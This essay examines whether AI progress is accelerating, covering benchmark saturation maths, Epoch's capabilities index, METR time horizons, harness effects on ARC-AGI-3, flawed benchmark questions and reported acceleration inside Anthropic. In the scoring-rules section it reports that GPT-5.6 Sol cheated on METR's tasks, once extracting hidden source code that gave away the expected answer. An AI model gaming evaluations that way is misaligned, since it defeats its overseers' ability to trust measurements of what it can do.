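Switchboard lasted about two decades before the best recognisers approached its limit, but some recent AI tests have lasted only months. One is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules. OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and its GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 7.8%. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra, released that September, scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

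A test can saturate quickly even when progress is steady. Many people take such rapid saturation as a sign that AI is improving faster than before, and they may be right, but the speed alone doesn't show it.

### Saturation at a steady pace

Suppose a model with ability $\theta$ solves a task of difficulty $b$ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

This is the logistic function. The number $a$, called discrimination, sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. Rearranging gives

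$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a(\theta - b)$$

The left side is −2.94 when $p$ is 5% and +2.94 when it is 95%. If the share of tasks solved on a whole test follows the same curve, discrimination times ability must rise by 5.9 for that share to go from 5% to 95%. This takes about two years at 3 units a year and one year at 6.

A new test can saturate in half the time because ability is growing twice as fast, or because ability is growing at the old pace and the test has twice the discrimination. Discrimination can be higher because the tasks are more alike in difficulty. Suppose ability rises by one unit a year and every task has a discrimination of 6. If all the tasks are equally hard, the test goes from 5% to 95% in about one year. If their difficulties follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a unit, it takes about 1.9 years, because models solve the easy tasks well before the hard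 ones.

The starting score matters too. If the best model already scores 40% on a test, the score has to rise only 3.4 more units to reach 95%, which takes 1.1 years at 3 units a year.

Comparing the lifetimes of two tests reveals little about the pace of progress unless their difficulty is known on a common scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* makes the related complaint that developers keep replacing saturated tests with harder ones whose scores aren't comparable, so nobody can draw a long trend line through them.

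### The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons

One solution is to run the same models on several tests. If enough models have been tested on both an old test and a new one, a statistical method can jointly estimate each test's difficulty and each model's ability. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index's unit is arbitrary. Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them.

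METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time as its scale. It times people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon $h$ is the length of task that it completes half the time. For a task that takes a person time $t$, the fitted curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

This is the logistic function again, with the logarithm of the time a human takes in place of difficulty. The exponent $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon completes 80% of one-hour tasks.

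*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon therefore doubled about every six months up to o1 and about every three and a half months after that.

The last figure is very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and left too few unsolved to show the limit of its ability. Lee points out that its apparent lead over GPT-5.2, released two months earlier with half the horizon, could be a statistical artefact. But even if Opus 4.6's horizon were only 5 hours, there would still be a speed-up since o1, with a doubling time of just under five months.

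The choice of scale matters here as much as it does for error rates. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Most of the progress from GPT-4 to o1 was in that easy range. If Fithian is right, METR's chart probably overstates progress in those years and so understates how much progress sped up afterwards.

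The choice of tasks also affects the measured pace. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of older models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The switch alone added between 1.3 and 1.9 doublings to the measured progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

### Epoch's test for acceleration

The most careful test of whether AI progress has sped up is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. It uses four measures:

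- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- a mathematics index that Epoch built from several tests, including school competition problems and FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, where $t$ is time and the other letters are constants estimated from the data:

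| Curve | Form | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | $a + bt$ | Constant |
| Two straight lines | One for reasoning models, one for the rest | Can jump once and change slope |
| Line with an optional break | One line, or two joined at a date the data suggest | Changes at most once |
| Logarithmic speed-up | $a + t(b + c \ln t)$ | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Rises steadily |
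| Power law | $a + b(t + t_0)^p$ | Rises if $p > 1$ |
| Exponential | $a + b\,e^{ct}$ | Rises in proportion to itself |
| Hyperbola | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Becomes infinite at time $t_0$ |

Reasoning models, like the translation models in thinking mode, write out intermediate steps before they answer. The first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024.

Epoch compared the curves by how well they predicted results they had not been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the curve's error over the following six months, added one more observation and repeated the process. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly to check that it wasn't mistaking more frequent model releases for faster progress, and the conclusions held in all four.

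Epoch found strong evidence that progress on the capabilities index, the time horizons and the mathematics index has accelerated since 2023, rather than following a single straight line. The pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best across the three measures. In that fit, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so the results don't establish an exact growth rate or rule out a pace that is still rising.

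On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. Epoch suggests this is because the benchmark allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions in which companies have recently trained their models. The benchmark also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone undetected. In *WeirdML Time Horizons*, the benchmark's developer converts the results into human working time and finds that it doubles every five months, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's estimate for the same Opus model is 12 hours. The two figures aren't comparable, because METR timed experienced contractors, some of whom could use AI help, while WeirdML's standard is a typical AI researcher working without it.

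Agreement among three of the four measures is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the measures score many of the same models and their tests overlap. For example, WeirdML results are part of the capabilities index.

Epoch warns that the three accelerating measures consist mostly of mathematics and programming. Companies have targeted these subjects, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up in work that is harder to check.

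### The index since April 2026

Epoch AI later repeated the comparison with data up to 1 September 2026. The best score on the capabilities index had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models between March 2023 and February 2025. An earlier Epoch analysis had estimated that the rate of improvement rose in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. That analysis also used scores from 2021 and 2022, which Epoch considers very uncertain.

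The public scores up to June 2026 show no sign of a second acceleration. The best score rose from 136.6 with o1-mini in September 2024 to 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025, and then to 162.5 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The rate was about 15 points a year in both periods.

The slower early pace may be misleading. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the first non-reasoning model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 nearly a year later. Over the following year, non-reasoning models gained 11 points. Most of the difference between 6 and 14 points a year therefore comes from the flat stretch after GPT-4, which was far ahead of its rivals when it came out. Switchboard's record has the same problem because it starts with Cambridge's unusually good 2000 system.

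Progress was clearly faster from 2024 onward than in the year after GPT-4. But if non-reasoning models were already gaining 11 points a year, reasoning models explain less of the speed-up than the two slopes suggest. Epoch notes that several changes came within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer.

### Scoring rules

The faults that distort speech and translation scores affect these newer tests too, and the effects can be larger. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

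| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of the three figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings or more. If horizons double every four months, the choice of scoring rule can shift the estimate by about a year and a half of progress.

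### Test set-up

ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra come from different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to a test. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes between requests. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and it condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. The table shows the scores for four of the six reasoning settings.

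| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the reasoning setting. In July, OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the model's reasoning and condensed its history.

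Both harnesses are reasonable ways to test models. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter is closer to how people use the products. But putting scores from both on one curve is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 7.8% with 62.7%, which is still a very large gain in two months.

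The harness also affects when the test became saturated. Strands Agents, which develops software for running AI agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% using that software. The model, released in July 2026, scored 30.16% on the official leaderboard. The claim needs independent confirmation because Strands Agents is reporting on its own product. If it is correct, a model released before Astra could already have nearly completed the test.

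Human baselines on ARC-AGI-3 are as hard to define as those for transcription. ARC Prize says people can solve the games completely, but OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average human tester scored 48%. ARC Prize also found that on 96% of levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. That comparison leaves out people who gave up.

### Faulty questions

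Faulty questions can limit the best possible score on a benchmark, as faulty reference transcripts did on Switchboard. SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix real software bugs. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. It found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had flawed checks that reject correct solutions. If those checks rejected every correct solution, even a perfect programmer would score only about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores.

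In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected edition of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The mathematics index in the April study used the uncorrected problems, so rerunning it with the new edition might change the size of the acceleration. The acceleration probably wouldn't disappear, since the capabilities index and the time horizons also show one.

Benchmark curves are also hard to interpret when leading models have similar scores. Oh found on a test of 57 academic subjects that comparisons among the top ten models were the least reliable, and that including more subjects didn't make them more reliable. A curve of best results consists entirely of such comparisons, so a single step on it is weak evidence of progress.

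### Work inside AI companies

Test tasks are tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several differences that METR acknowledges, such as automatic scoring and the absence of other people or programs to coordinate with. Witkin also objects that the group of people METR timed was small and unrepresentative.

In November 2026, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own researchers' use of AI. The models completed 80% of tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The 80% horizons estimated from capability scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. METR had expected a gap, but a smaller one, because a specialist can finish a task up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers it timed.

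As with speech recognisers, a constant gap would leave the measured pace unchanged. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. This evidence is important if correct, but it covers only a few months at one company, and his 16-minute estimate includes his own adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Researchers may also give better models harder work, which would keep the success rate down even as the models improve.

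METR has responded to the general problem by widening its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents new results on tasks related to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

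These results support Epoch's warning about mathematics and programming. They show that models are weaker at judgement, but not how quickly that weakness is shrinking. Measuring the pace would require testing later models on the same tasks.

### Whether progress at Anthropic has doubled

The strongest recent claim of acceleration concerns one company, Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining its internal data and published a report on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

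Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. It also reports that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. METR put the real figure between 1.3 and 3. However, automating more of the research could make progress faster still.

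The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusion but concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept the same pace. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

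One laboratory can speed up a lot without changing the field's record, as Microsoft did in speech recognition in 2011. Epoch's measure rose by a steady 15 points a year up to June 2026, which fits that explanation, though it would not have included a gain that was still internal to the company.

### How far the older records are a guide

The rapid pace of speech recognition progress on Switchboard over the 27 months to August 2017 didn't last, which is a good reason to distrust short trends. Epoch's trend line for reasoning models is based on 13 record scores over only 21 months.

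Long flat stretches misled people in the other direction, including the writers who announced a plateau around 2010. In both cases, the curve did not indicate that a change was coming. Second Thoughts adds that someone with a speech recognition curve in 2013 might have predicted speech scores for 2015, but could not have foreseen the rise in reading comprehension scores after 2016.

Speech and translation benchmarks are a limited guide to the pace of general AI models because each record follows a single skill, and Switchboard's followed a single set of telephone calls. General models improve at many skills together, and the best translators at WMT in 2024 and 2025 were models that weren't built specifically for translation. An index that combines many tests is less likely to flatten when one of them reaches its limit.

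The amount of funding is different too. Progress on telephone speech probably slowed after DARPA's EARS programme ended, whereas several large companies now compete to build general models. That competition could keep progress fast for longer, but it also makes it depend on spending that can't grow this quickly forever. *METR Time Horizons* plots a scenario in which horizons slow to doubling every seven months again by the end of 2026. METR's November update shows no clear sign of such a slowdown.

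Unlike error rates, time horizons and capability indices have no fixed limit, but they are still constrained by the tests used to measure them. Switchboard's curve flattened when little room for improvement remained. METR's curve can keep rising after its tests run short of hard tasks, but the confidence intervals widen, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6. Readers can easily miss this if they look only at the line on the chart.

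Perhaps the largest difference is that general models can help to build their successors. There were small precedents, such as Whisper large-v2 transcribing audio to train its successor, but no speech recogniser could write code or plan experiments. If METR is right about Anthropic, the speech and translation records contain nothing comparable, and their slowdowns are weak evidence that progress in general models will slow too.

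The older records are therefore much more useful for spotting measurement errors than for predicting how fast AI will improve. A forecast with a stated range, such as Epoch's, is a better test of the pace. Epoch's straight-line forecast reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176 for a new record model. If the best public score rose at twice the recent pace from Claude Fable 5 onward, it would be about 178 by then, just above that range. A company could still be improving that quickly without changing the public score if it kept its strongest models unreleased.
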